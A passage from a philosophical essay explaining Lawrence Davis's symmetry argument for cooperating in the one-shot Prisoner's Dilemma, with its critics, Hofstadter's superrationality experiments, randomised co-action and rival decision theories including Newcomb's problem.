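# Lawrence Davis's symmetry argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma

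## What problem was Davis trying to solve?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The standard view in game theory is that a rational player defects. The philosopher Lawrence H. Davis argued against this view with a version of the symmetry argument, which he published in 1977 and defended in 1985. According to this argument, rational players in the same position will choose alike, so each should choose the option that is better for both if both choose it, which is to cooperate.

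### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering the Prisoner's Dilemma around 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport gives one version in his essay *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Police find stolen goods in two men's apartments and put the men in separate cells. The prosecutor can already convict both of possession but needs a confession to convict either of burglary. If both men confess, each serves three years. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five. If neither confesses, each serves one year for possession.

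Staying silent is cooperating with the partner, and confessing is defecting. Payoffs, where more is better, are easier to work with than years in prison. J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) uses the payoffs below, with Row's first in each cell and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

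Game theorists call the four payoffs T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator (3); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (2); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (0). Steven Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), defines the simplest form of the game only by the ordering T > R > P > S, so the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma if T were 300. The sizes of the gaps matter only when a player has to weigh outcomes by their probabilities, which the main argument for defecting doesn't require.

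### The case for defecting

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better for Row in both cases, and Column has no other options, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do.

This is an argument from dominance. One action dominates another if it gives a better result whatever the other player does. Column has the same payoffs, so defecting dominates for Column too. Both players defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

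Choosing at random does not help. Let *q* be the probability that Column cooperates. Row can expect 2*q* from cooperating and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from defecting. The difference is one point for every value of *q*. If Row cooperates with probability *p*, Row's expected payoff is

1 + 2*q* − *p*,

and for any fixed *q* this is highest when *p* is zero.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. If both cooperate, either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switched would drop from 1 to 0, so neither has any reason to switch. There is also no equilibrium in which a player randomises, since the formula above shows that any player with a positive chance of cooperating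 would gain by reducing it to zero.

Howard also mentions caution, since defecting guarantees a player at least 1, while cooperating may leave them with nothing. But he considers dominance the most powerful reason to defect. Dominance gives Row a reason to defect whatever Row expects Column to do and whatever Row's attitude to risk. By contrast, a Nash equilibrium is a property of a pair of choices, so a player who aims for one still needs some reason to expect the other player to do their part, and a bold player might not be moved by caution.

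The problem is that two players who follow this seemingly flawless advice both end up worse off than two players who ignore it. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. Louis Marinoff's doctoral thesis on the game, *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes Rapoport's diagnosis from 1966. Rapoport thought that either "rational" has no clear meaning in non-zero-sum games that allow no negotiation, or people have created paradoxes by carrying over a definition from zero-sum games. He later suggested splitting the concept into individual and collective rationality. On that proposal, defecting is individually rational, cooperating is collectively rational, and the dilemma is a conflict between the two.

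Davis argued that cooperating can be the rational choice for each player individually, even when that player cares only about their own payoff.

### What the puzzle rules out

Davis needed a reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing the game. There are many easy ways to get two people to cooperate in a similar situation, but most of them work by changing the game.

In Davis's problem, the players meet only once. If they met repeatedly with no known last round, each could answer defection with defection in the next round, and cooperation could be an equilibrium. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, both defect on the last round because neither can be punished later. Knowing this, they also defect on the round before, and so on back to the first. Real people often behave otherwise. In 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair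 did not defect throughout. Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that this did not show it would be rational to cooperate in a single game. Experiments with repeated play therefore have little bearing on Davis's question.

The players cannot communicate either, but this restriction matters less than one might expect. In his *Prisoner's Dilemma* essay, Rapoport imagines letting the two men talk and agree to stay silent. Back in his cell, each has to decide whether to keep the agreement. He goes free if he breaks it while the other man keeps it, and gets five years if he keeps it while the other man breaks it. This choice has the same structure as the original one. An unenforceable promise therefore does not help the prisoners unless they are already the sort of people who keep promises and trust each other to do so.

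The payoffs in the table must also include everything the players care about. If a prisoner fears his partner's revenge, or would feel bad about betraying a friend, the payoffs should reflect that, and the game may then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard gives an example, which he uses for relatives who share genes. Suppose each player cares about the sum of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each of them, either mixed outcome 3, and mutual defection 2. Cooperating yields 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 3 rather than 2 against a defector, so it dominates and there is no dilemma. The claim that decent people would cooperate may well be true, but it is about a game with different payoffs.

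For the puzzle to hold, then, each player must care only about their own result, though they need not be selfish in the everyday sense. Kuhn notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the same dilemma can arise for people pursuing any goals, as long as their goals differ and the payoffs fall in the right order. Two charities competing for donors, for example, could face it.

### What each player has to know

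Game theorists usually also assume that the rules, the payoffs and the rationality of both players are common knowledge, meaning that both players know these things, know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The dominance argument does not depend on any of this because, as Kuhn observes, players need to know only their own payoffs to use it. It still works if Row doesn't know Column's payoffs or thinks Column is a fool. If Column decides by tossing a fair coin, for example, Row can expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so defecting keeps its one-point advantage.

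In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player needs to work out what the other will do to have a reason to defect, but a small change to the payoffs makes knowledge of the other player matter. If Column gets only 1.5, rather than 3, for defecting against a cooperator, Column no longer has a dominant action. It is better for Column to cooperate with a cooperator (2 rather than 1.5) and to defect against a defector (1 rather than 0). Row's payoffs are unchanged, so defecting is still dominant for Row. If Column knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row is rational, Column can work out that Row will defect, and so will defect as well. Kuhn suggests the name "common knowledge PD" for games of this type.

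The symmetry argument depends on common knowledge of rationality. It starts from the premise that the other player is also rational, faces the same choice, and will reason to the same answer. Howard compares the players to two good students given the same sum to calculate. The premise fails if the other player decides by tossing a coin. Even if Column is rational, Row can't use the argument without knowing that. The argument also needs the higher levels of common knowledge, because if Row knows that Column is rational but Column thinks Row is irrational, they are reasoning from different beliefs and so are not really in the same position.

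Row's expected payoff is 1 + 2*q* − *p*, where *p* is Row's probability of cooperating and *q* is Column's. If *q* is held fixed, Row does best by never cooperating. If Row instead sets *q* equal to *p*, on the ground that the two players will decide alike, the payoff becomes 1 + *p*, which is highest when Row cooperates for certain. The disagreement is over whether Row can justifiably set *q* equal to *p* when neither player's choice affects the other's.

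The standard story already uses symmetry. Rapoport takes one prisoner through the dominance reasoning, then adds that the other, being in the same situation, reaches the same conclusion by the same reasoning, so both confess. He uses the likeness between the prisoners to predict the outcome after the first has decided. In the symmetry argument, a prisoner can take that likeness into account while he is still deciding.

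### From Rapoport to Davis

*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) credits Rapoport with possibly the earliest statement of the case for cooperating. He argued that rational players will choose the same action because the game is symmetric, and that they will cooperate because mutual cooperation gives both a higher payoff than mutual defection. Howard traces the idea to a few pages of Rapoport's 1966 textbook *Two-Person Game Theory*.

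He adds that Rapoport did not press it strongly. Rapoport soon supported another solution, the theory of metagames, which Nigel Howard (not the J. V. Howard of the 1988 paper) set out at length in 1971. In a metagame, players choose policies for responding to each other's choices, and then policies for responding to those policies. Two levels above the original game, there is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. But the two prisoners cannot use such policies, because a man alone in a cell cannot make his choice depend on what his partner does. In the later essay about the two burglars, Rapoport's solution is trust, and the symmetry argument does not appear.

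Davis gave the argument a sustained philosophical defence in "Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality", a nine-page paper published in the *American Philosophical Quarterly* in October 1977. Other philosophers soon took it up. David Lewis cited it in "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem" (1979), which connects the game to a puzzle about how to choose when a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of one's choice. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter, independently of Rapoport, put forward similar reasoning for games with any number of players in his *Scientific American* column.

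In 1985 Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden reprinted Davis's paper in their anthology *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation* (University of British Columbia Press), where it opens a part on morality and the possibility of rational cooperation. Davis's second piece, "Is the Symmetry Argument Valid?", appears much later in the volume, directly after a reprint of Lewis's paper and among chapters on whether the Prisoner's Dilemma is a version of the predictor puzzle. Replies to the argument continued into the 1990s. The economist Ken Binmore published a reformulation and a long rebuttal in 1994, and *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which returns to Davis's own numbered steps, appeared in the journal *Dialogue* in 1995.

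## How does Davis's argument run, and what does it assume?

Davis set out his argument in numbered steps, which Richard Reiner reprinted and examined in *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. According to Reiner, Davis concludes that reason prescribes cooperation in a single game "under certain conditions". The list below reconstructs the argument from later accounts, chiefly Howard's, and its wording and numbering are not Davis's.

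1. Both players are rational, and this is common knowledge.
2. Reason prescribes exactly one action to each player.
3. The players' situations are alike, so reason prescribes the same action to both.
4. Rational players do what reason prescribes.
5. So the players will act alike, and each can know this in advance.
6. This rules out the mixed outcomes, in which one player cooperates and the other defects.
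7. Each player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
8. So reason prescribes cooperation.

### Where a defector disagrees

Someone who believes in dominance can accept the first seven steps and still deny that cooperation follows. The first five are compatible with the view that defection is the one action reason prescribes. The players are in the same position, so both defect, and each can know beforehand that they will act alike. Steps 6 and 7 are also compatible with this view, because the mixed outcomes won't occur if both players defect, and both would still rather have had 2 than 1.

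The first seven steps can therefore all be true on a view that makes the eighth false, so the argument needs a further premise to be valid. One premise that would suffice is that when a player knows that only two outcomes are possible, reason prescribes the action that is part of the better one.

The problem with Davis's argument is its use of the word "possible". If reason prescribes exactly one action, and rational players always do what it prescribes, then only one outcome is possible, and either mutual cooperation or mutual defection is as impossible as the mixed outcomes. Both are open only in the sense that a player who hasn't finished reasoning doesn't yet know which will happen. That player has two hypotheses about what reason prescribes and picks the one that would be better if true, which is no reason to believe it.

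A defender of Davis's argument can reply that the answer to a sum doesn't depend on the interests of the person doing it, whereas what a player should do is supposed to depend on how well the player will fare. That is fair, but believers in dominance also care how well the player will fare. They compare cooperating with defecting while holding fixed whatever the other player in fact does, and the reply gives no reason to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection instead.

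The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass have proposed the precise assumption that players believe each other to be rational and would still believe this if they themselves had chosen differently. Row can then consider choosing differently without having to hold Column's action fixed, which allows a comparison closer to Davis's. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, applies the assumption to the standard payoffs.

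This settles very little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Column's action may vary with Row's in any way, Row can reject an action only if its best result is worse than the worst result of some alternative. Cooperating yields 0 or 2, and defecting yields 1 or 3. These ranges overlap, so Row can reject neither action. Halpern and Pass also exclude any outcome that gives a player less than that player could have guaranteed. Defecting guarantees at least 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0, so this test excludes both outcomes in which only one player cooperates but allows mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

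To get cooperation, Fourny has to add a rule that selects the best outcome among those where everyone does the same thing. He proves that in any symmetric game this outcome passes both of Halpern and Pass's tests, but mutual defection passes them too. Row therefore has to suppose that Column would have matched Row's action, whichever it was, and not just that Column might have acted differently. The believer in dominance will ask what entitles Row to suppose this when neither choice affects the other.

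Senci and Tohmé (2021), in *Similarity as an Extension of Symmetry and its Application to Superrationality*, have a different worry about players who reason this way. A player who can think only about what both will do together can't ask "what if I had done otherwise?", which in this game leads to the advantages of defecting. Senci and Tohmé call such players "puppets of reason" and suggest that they lack agency. This criticism applies to players who can't consider acting alone, but it is weaker against Fourny's players, who can ask the question and give the unusual answer that the other player would have done otherwise too.

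### Must there be exactly one rational action?

People who accept dominance reasoning also accept step 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because dominance singles out defection. Davis can't use dominance to support the step. He has to rely on the claim that reason prescribes exactly one action before he has shown which one.

If reason instead permits either action, it permits either one to both players, since they are in the same situation. Row can then cooperate while Column defects, without either making a mistake. Step 5 is then false, and the mixed outcomes can no longer be ruled out. Row may be certain that Column is rational and still not know what Column will do. An exact copy of Row might be expected to choose as Row does, but Davis's players need share only their rationality and their situation.

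The best-known defence of uniqueness is in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He argues that everyone who understands a valid argument must accept it, since otherwise reasoning would be a matter of preference. For example, two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, without any contact between them.

This shows that rational people will agree when a question has one right answer, but not that every question has only one. If the same two children are asked for a number whose square is 4, one may write 2 and the other −2. Both are right, and arithmetic is still objective. Hofstadter needs a separate reason to think that the Prisoner's Dilemma resembles the division.

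Game theory has an established tradition of assuming that a decision problem has a unique rational solution. Senci and Tohmé trace this assumption to what they call the Harsanyi doctrine, after the economist John Harsanyi. The doctrine holds that every fully described decision problem has a unique solution, which may involve chance, and that players with common knowledge of rationality will all reason their way to it. But Harsanyi's own analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma ends in mutual defection, so uniqueness alone does not support cooperating.

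On Senci and Tohmé's reading, Hofstadter gets a different result by adding that a rational solution must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that fails this condition. Combined with the requirement that the players act alike, the condition leaves only mutual cooperation. The argument is valid, but someone who believes that rational players defect already thinks that rational play can be inefficient, and will say that the new condition assumes what is in dispute.

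### What if the players can randomise?

It might also be rational to randomize. Two players who reason identically and each decide to cooperate with probability *p* may still act differently, because each rolls their own dice. In that case, step 6 does not follow from the similarity between the players.

With the standard payoffs this changes nothing. Each player can again expect 1 + *p*, so they do best to cooperate for certain.

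Now raise the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 5 and leave everything else alone. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both cooperate with probability *p*², both defect with probability (1 − *p*)², and each player has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*) of being the lone defector, so each can expect

2*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − 2*p*².

This rises until *p* reaches 3/4 and then falls. At its peak the four outcomes contribute to Row's payoff as follows.

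| Outcome | Probability | Row's payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9/16 | 2 | 18/16 |
| Only Column cooperates | 3/16 | 5 | 15/16 |
| Only Row cooperates | 3/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

The total is 34/16, or 2.125, compared with 2 for certain cooperation, so both players gain slightly. If the rational choice is whatever is best when both players make it, then the rational choice in this game is the gamble. The mixed outcomes that the argument was supposed to exclude then occur with probability 3/8.

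V. Sasidevan and Sitabhra Sinha turned this into a general theory in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*. In what they call a co-action equilibrium, each player picks the probability that gives the highest payoff on the assumption that everyone in the same position picks it too. With a sucker's payoff of 0, certain cooperation is best as long as T is no more than 2R. Above that, the players should cooperate with probability

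*p* = (T − 2P) / 2(T − R − P).

The players' combined payoffs explain the threshold. Mutual cooperation gives them 2R in total, and a mixed outcome gives them T. When T exceeds 2R, they gain on average by letting one exploit the other, provided that each is equally likely to be the exploiter. As T grows, *p* falls towards one half but never reaches it. With T at 300, each player should cooperate with a probability just above one half and can expect a payoff of about 76.

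Davis's conclusion therefore depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order, at least when players can randomize, whereas the dominance argument depends only on the order. Davis's argument also faces a problem when the players' temptations differ. If Row gets 3 for defecting alone and Column gets 5, both still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if they have to share a value of *p*, Row would prefer 1 and Column would prefer 3/4, so no single choice is best for both.

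Sasidevan and Sinha say their theory differs from the views of Rapoport and Hofstadter, in which the players always take the same action. They also believe it is the first to allow cooperation with some probability in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. This gives Hofstadter too little credit, because in his June 1983 column he had already calculated what players can expect if both cooperate with the same probability *p*. His payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, so each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*². This rises until *p* = 1, because the lone defector's 5 is less than the combined 6 from mutual cooperation. He then left his readers to repeat the calculation for a game with a stronger temptation to defect.

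Experiments also give co-action little support. Sasidevan and Sinha point out that people in single games cooperate about half the time on average, with a lot of variation, which fits neither universal defection nor universal cooperation. But under their own theory, everyone cooperates whenever T is at most 2R, so an average over many experiments is a weak test.

A player whose die comes up "cooperate" may well wonder why they should obey it. Hofstadter answers that anyone who would ignore an unwelcome roll never really decided to abide by the die. He may be right about what deciding is, but the player is still tempted to defect. In the game with a temptation payoff of 5, a player who defects for certain against someone cooperating three times in four can expect 4 rather than 2.125. This is the dominance argument again, and anyone who found it convincing against someone certain to cooperate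 will find it just as convincing here.

### What the players must know about each other

Step 1 requires common knowledge, which is a demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* illustrates this with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may know that the instructor will be late while thinking that nobody else does. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The prisoners can't make such an announcement from their cells, so the argument has to assume that their rationality is already common knowledge.

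The argument assumes that each player knows the other is rational. Howard observes that this assumption isn't clear until someone has defined "rational", and that game theory is itself partly an attempt to find the definition. He thinks it succeeds for zero-sum games but not for others. Row's reasoning is circular if Row needs to know what rational players do in order to predict Column, but needs to predict Column in order to work out what rational players do.

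The symmetry argument avoids this circle because Step 5 is only the claim that the players will act alike. Row can know that without knowing what either will do, just as one of Howard's two students can know, before starting the sum, that both will get the same answer. But the argument then depends on there being one correct answer.

One contributor to the online forum discussion *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* goes further and calls perfect rationality incoherent, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which concern what formal systems can prove and what programs can compute. Howard gives a simple example of the problem, in which two programs each decide what to do by simulating the other, so neither ever finishes. The forum contributor thinks the argument still works if the players are very good reasoners with limited computing power. That seems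 right about the regress, since a player who relies on symmetry doesn't simulate the other player. But the players' limits can differ, and then their situations are no longer quite alike.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter built common knowledge into the definition of his ideal reasoners. Each must be rational and must also rely on the others being rational, on their relying on everyone else being rational, and so on. He calls a group of reasoners related in this way superrational, so one person can't be superrational alone. From there his argument is much like Davis's: reason will lead all of them to the same choice, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, so each should cooperate.

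The symmetry argument has the advantage of applying to any number of players, and it also shows why they sometimes have to randomise. In Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to one of twenty people. Any of them may claim it by telegram, but there is no prize unless exactly one person does. If all twenty take the same action, they get nothing. If each instead rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only if it lands on a particular number, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is about 38%. Each player then has a little under a 2% chance of winning, which is the best they can do if they all follow the same rule.

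Hofstadter also acknowledged how easily such arrangements collapse. His friend Bob Wolf, a logician, proposed a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Whoever pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves all those who refrained with nothing. Wolf said he would push, although refraining isn't dominated here, as cooperating is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who thinks the others act independently should push only if each of them has more than about an 11% chance of pushing. But a player who suspects that someone might waver will realise that the others suspect the same, and that this gives them all a better reason to waver. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks clever players may be more prone to it than slow ones, because they see the danger sooner.

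### How people actually chose

In 1983 Hofstadter sent a letter to twenty friends, inviting each to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen, with one choice for all the games. *Scientific American* funded the prizes. Two cooperators would earn $3 each, and two defectors $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Hofstadter told the players to care only about their own winnings and not to consult anyone.

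Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Hofstadter had hoped that a majority would cooperate, and he was disappointed even in those who did. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be tricked into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than trick someone else into buying it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. None of the three cooperated for the superrational reason. The physicist Sidney Nagel, who defected, lost sleep looking for a reason to cooperate and couldn't find one, because nothing he did would affect anybody else.

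Scott Buresh came closest to the reasoning Hofstadter wanted. He assumed the others were thinking as he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and correctly concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He then worked out that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected.

Buresh's forecast shows that people can be similar enough to be predictable but not similar enough for the symmetry argument. Hofstadter had made a similar forecast. The first seven replies were five to two for defection, which suggested a final split of about fourteen to six, exactly what he got. But for Davis's argument to apply, each player would have had to know that all the others would make the same choice as that player, not just that the group would split in a predictable way.

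The argument's first premise was false of these players, so the result doesn't refute it. Hofstadter later wished he had included a paragraph stressing that everyone was rational, but a paragraph probably wouldn't have given twenty people common knowledge of that. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* suggests a more practical approach: estimating how many of the others reason as you do, and choosing as if for that group alone. The commenter thinks that defecting was correct in 1983 on this approach, because hardly anyone was reasoning that way.

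The payoffs determine how large the group would have had to be for cooperating to pay. Suppose that *k* of the twenty players think alike and everyone else defects. Each of the *k* players gets 3(*k* − 1) dollars if they all cooperate and 19 if they all defect, so cooperating pays once there are eight of them. If six of the others are going to cooperate in any case, the group needs ten, because defectors would have more cooperators to exploit.

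In the same column, Hofstadter also invited his readers to play the Luring Lottery. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. The prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think seriously about it. In that case, the superrational policy was for each of them to roll an imaginary die with 6,667 faces and send in a single entry if one particular face came up. The expected prize would then have been nearly $520,000.

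More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Of these, 1,133 had the number 1 on them, but Hofstadter denied that even these people had cooperated, since almost none of them could have rolled a die first. A few readers did write to say that they had rolled the die and lost. Nine people wrote a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros), fourteen wrote a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros), and dozens tried to name something even bigger. The prize was effectively zero.

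## What do rival decision theories say about playing against a copy?

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Row plays against an exact copy, or against someone who reasons in exactly the same way. A copy chooses as Row does because it has the same make-up, whereas Davis's players choose alike because both are rational. Lewis (1979) makes this contrast in a footnote to *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, noting that two players can also be alike in being prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

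If Column is a copy of Row, the symmetry argument no longer needs two awkward premises. The first is that reason prescribes exactly one action, which is unnecessary because a copy of someone who reasons badly will make the same mistake. The second is common knowledge of rationality, which is unnecessary because Row only needs to know that Column is a copy. Row still has to decide whether that knowledge is a reason to cooperate, and the three theories below disagree about how to decide.

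### Evidential decision theory

According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the action whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. Row asks how well someone in this position could expect to do given that they had cooperated, and then given that they had defected. Suppose the two choices match with probability *m*, whichever action Row takes. The expected payoffs are

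cooperate: *m*R + (1 − *m*)S

defect: *m*P + (1 − *m*)T

Cooperating is better when *m*(R − P) is greater than (1 − *m*)(T − S), which rearranges to

*m* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

With the standard payoffs, Row can expect 2*m* from cooperating and 3 − 2*m* from defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *m* is above 0.75. Against a perfect copy, *m* is 1, and Row can expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

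In *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, Collins (2022) gets a threshold of about 0.714 for prisoners who face one year each if both stay silent, five each if both confess, and zero and ten if only one confesses. This is a little lower than in the game scored in points, because mutual silence saves each prisoner four years of the ten-year gap between the best and worst outcomes, while mutual cooperation gains each player only one point of a three-point gap. The threshold is always above one half, because T − S is always larger than R − P. Raising the temptation payoff in the points game to 300 raises the threshold to about 0.997.

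Collins himself rejects the calculation, arguing that the prisoners' choices are separate events and neither depends on the other. But the calculation requires only that the choices be correlated, which separate events can be, so his real objection is to using correlations to decide what to do.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers how high *m* might be for two ordinary people. Suppose both players come from a population in which an unknown fraction cooperates, so that Row's own choice is one observation of that population. If Row starts out thinking every fraction equally likely, cooperating raises the probability that Column cooperates from 1/2 to 2/3. That is below 0.75, so even an evidential reasoner defects against such a stranger when playing for the standard payoffs. Neal's own example has much more lopsided stakes, with a million dollars each for mutual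 cooperation and a thousand each for mutual defection. In that game, an evidential reasoner should cooperate unless they already know as much about the population as they would from watching about a thousand people, half of whom cooperated.

A further objection is that Row's act may provide no new evidence about Column. Row can usually notice an inclination to defect before acting, and if the players are alike in their inclinations, noticing it already gives Row all the evidence about Column that the act would. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's reply that if the players share a way of deliberating, knowing one's inclinations partway through isn't enough, because Row can find out how the deliberation ends only by deciding. This seems right for a copy, but it is less clear for two people who merely have similar temperaments.

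### Causal decision theory

According to causal decision theory, one should choose the action expected to have the best effects. Since Row's choice has no effect on Column's, Row uses the same probability *q* that Column cooperates when evaluating both options. Defecting is then still one point better whatever *q* is, and *m* doesn't appear in the comparison.

*m* can affect *q*, but defecting stays one point ahead whatever *q* is. If Row is certain of a match and is leaning towards cooperating, Row should expect Column to cooperate too. Defecting then looks worth 3 and cooperating 2. As Row comes round to defecting, *q* falls towards zero, and the values approach 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Row's prospects are now much worse, but Row has no reason to turn back, because cooperating still looks worth one point less. Lewis accepts this consequence and says he would defect however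 alike the two players were and however certain they were of deciding alike.

Pairs of copies who reason like this get 1 point each, while pairs who cooperate get 2. Neal uses an example to explain why defectors do worse if they are rational. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with 90% cooperators and the other with 10%, and everyone plays against someone from their own group. Over the whole population, cooperators meet other cooperators 82% of the time and average 1.64 points, while defectors meet cooperators 18% of the time and average 1.36. But within each group, defectors average exactly one point more than cooperators. Cooperators do better overall because most of them belong to the mostly cooperative group, and nobody can join that group by cooperating.

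The causal theorist's answer is weaker against exact copies, because each group is then a pair who always choose alike. No cooperating pair contains a defector who did a point better, so the theorist has to rely on a claim about what Row would have got if Row had chosen differently and the copy had not.

### Is the Prisoner's Dilemma a Newcomb problem?

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which has only one chooser. Robert Nozick introduced the puzzle to philosophers in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. The chooser may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if they expected the chooser to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Evidential reasoners take only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million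 is there. Causal reasoners take both, because nothing they do now can change what is in the opaque box.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a pair of Newcomb problems. Each player defects by taking a thousand dollars from a transparent box, or cooperates by leaving it, which puts a million in the other player's opaque box. The standard payoffs fit this scheme exactly, with 1 point in the transparent box and 2 in the opaque one. The encyclopedia also says that any two-player Prisoner's Dilemma can take this form, which is true of the order of the payoffs but not of their sizes. If the temptation payoff were 5, for example, the transparent box would be worth 3 to Row if Column cooperated and 1 if Column defected.

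In Newcomb's problem a predictor fills the box, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the other player does. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The chooser must be unable to affect the prediction, but it can come before, during or after the choice. Nobody even needs to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could support one, such as putting a replica of the chooser in the same situation and seeing what it does. The replica needn't be very accurate. With a thousand and a million at stake, evidential and causal reasoners disagree once the average chance of a match exceeds 0.5005, and another person in the same predicament may well be similar enough for that. Lewis concludes that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Since such dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", he thinks philosophers can't dismiss Newcomb's problem as far-fetched.

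Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems. Badici (2023) explains Sobel's reasoning in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*. Row can be nearly certain that both players will do the same thing without treating either choice as evidence about the other. Suppose Row has independent grounds for being 99% sure that each player will defect. The probability of a match is then about 98%, far above the threshold. But if Row cooperates, the chance that Column also cooperates is still only 1%, so the expected value of cooperating is 0.02 and that of defecting is 1.02. The threshold works only if a match is equally likely whichever action Row takes.

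Badici accepts the example but denies that it refutes Lewis, who was concerned with similar reasoning, not just similar choices. In the other direction, Sobel (1991) argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that only some versions of Newcomb's problem are Prisoner's Dilemmas, because the predictor must also have the right preferences.

José Luis Bermúdez went further in 2013, arguing that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma coincide only if the players are highly confident of being replicas of each other, and that players this confident no longer face a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never required high confidence, as the figure of 0.5005 shows, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also defends Lewis. In 2015 Bermúdez classed Newcomb's problem as a parametric choice, in which the chooser treats everything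 else as fixed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma as a strategic choice, in which another person is also choosing. Neal considers a later version of this objection merely terminological, since the prisoners still have to choose and the theories still differ on what they should do.

Susan Hurley argued in 1991 that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are significantly different. In her view, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is attractive because of what two people can bring about together, not because one choice is evidence of the other. She thought the same intuition makes taking one box attractive in Newcomb's problem, but is unwarranted there. Someone persuaded by this could cooperate with a fellow prisoner and still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

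Neal raises a separate doubt that applies directly to Davis's argument. Newcomb's predictor studies a particular person, but a fellow prisoner's choice is as much evidence about anyone else of the same type as it is about Row. This is true of Davis's players, since Column's choice would be equally good evidence about any rational player. An exact copy's choice, however, is evidence about Row as an individual.

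Neal also thinks a causal reasoner should take one box if the predictor works by accurately simulating the chooser's thoughts. The chooser can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice determines what goes in the box. This argument doesn't give selfish twins a reason to cooperate, because whichever twin Row turns out to be, cooperating benefits only the other one.

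### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. They give the example of two accurate calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum.

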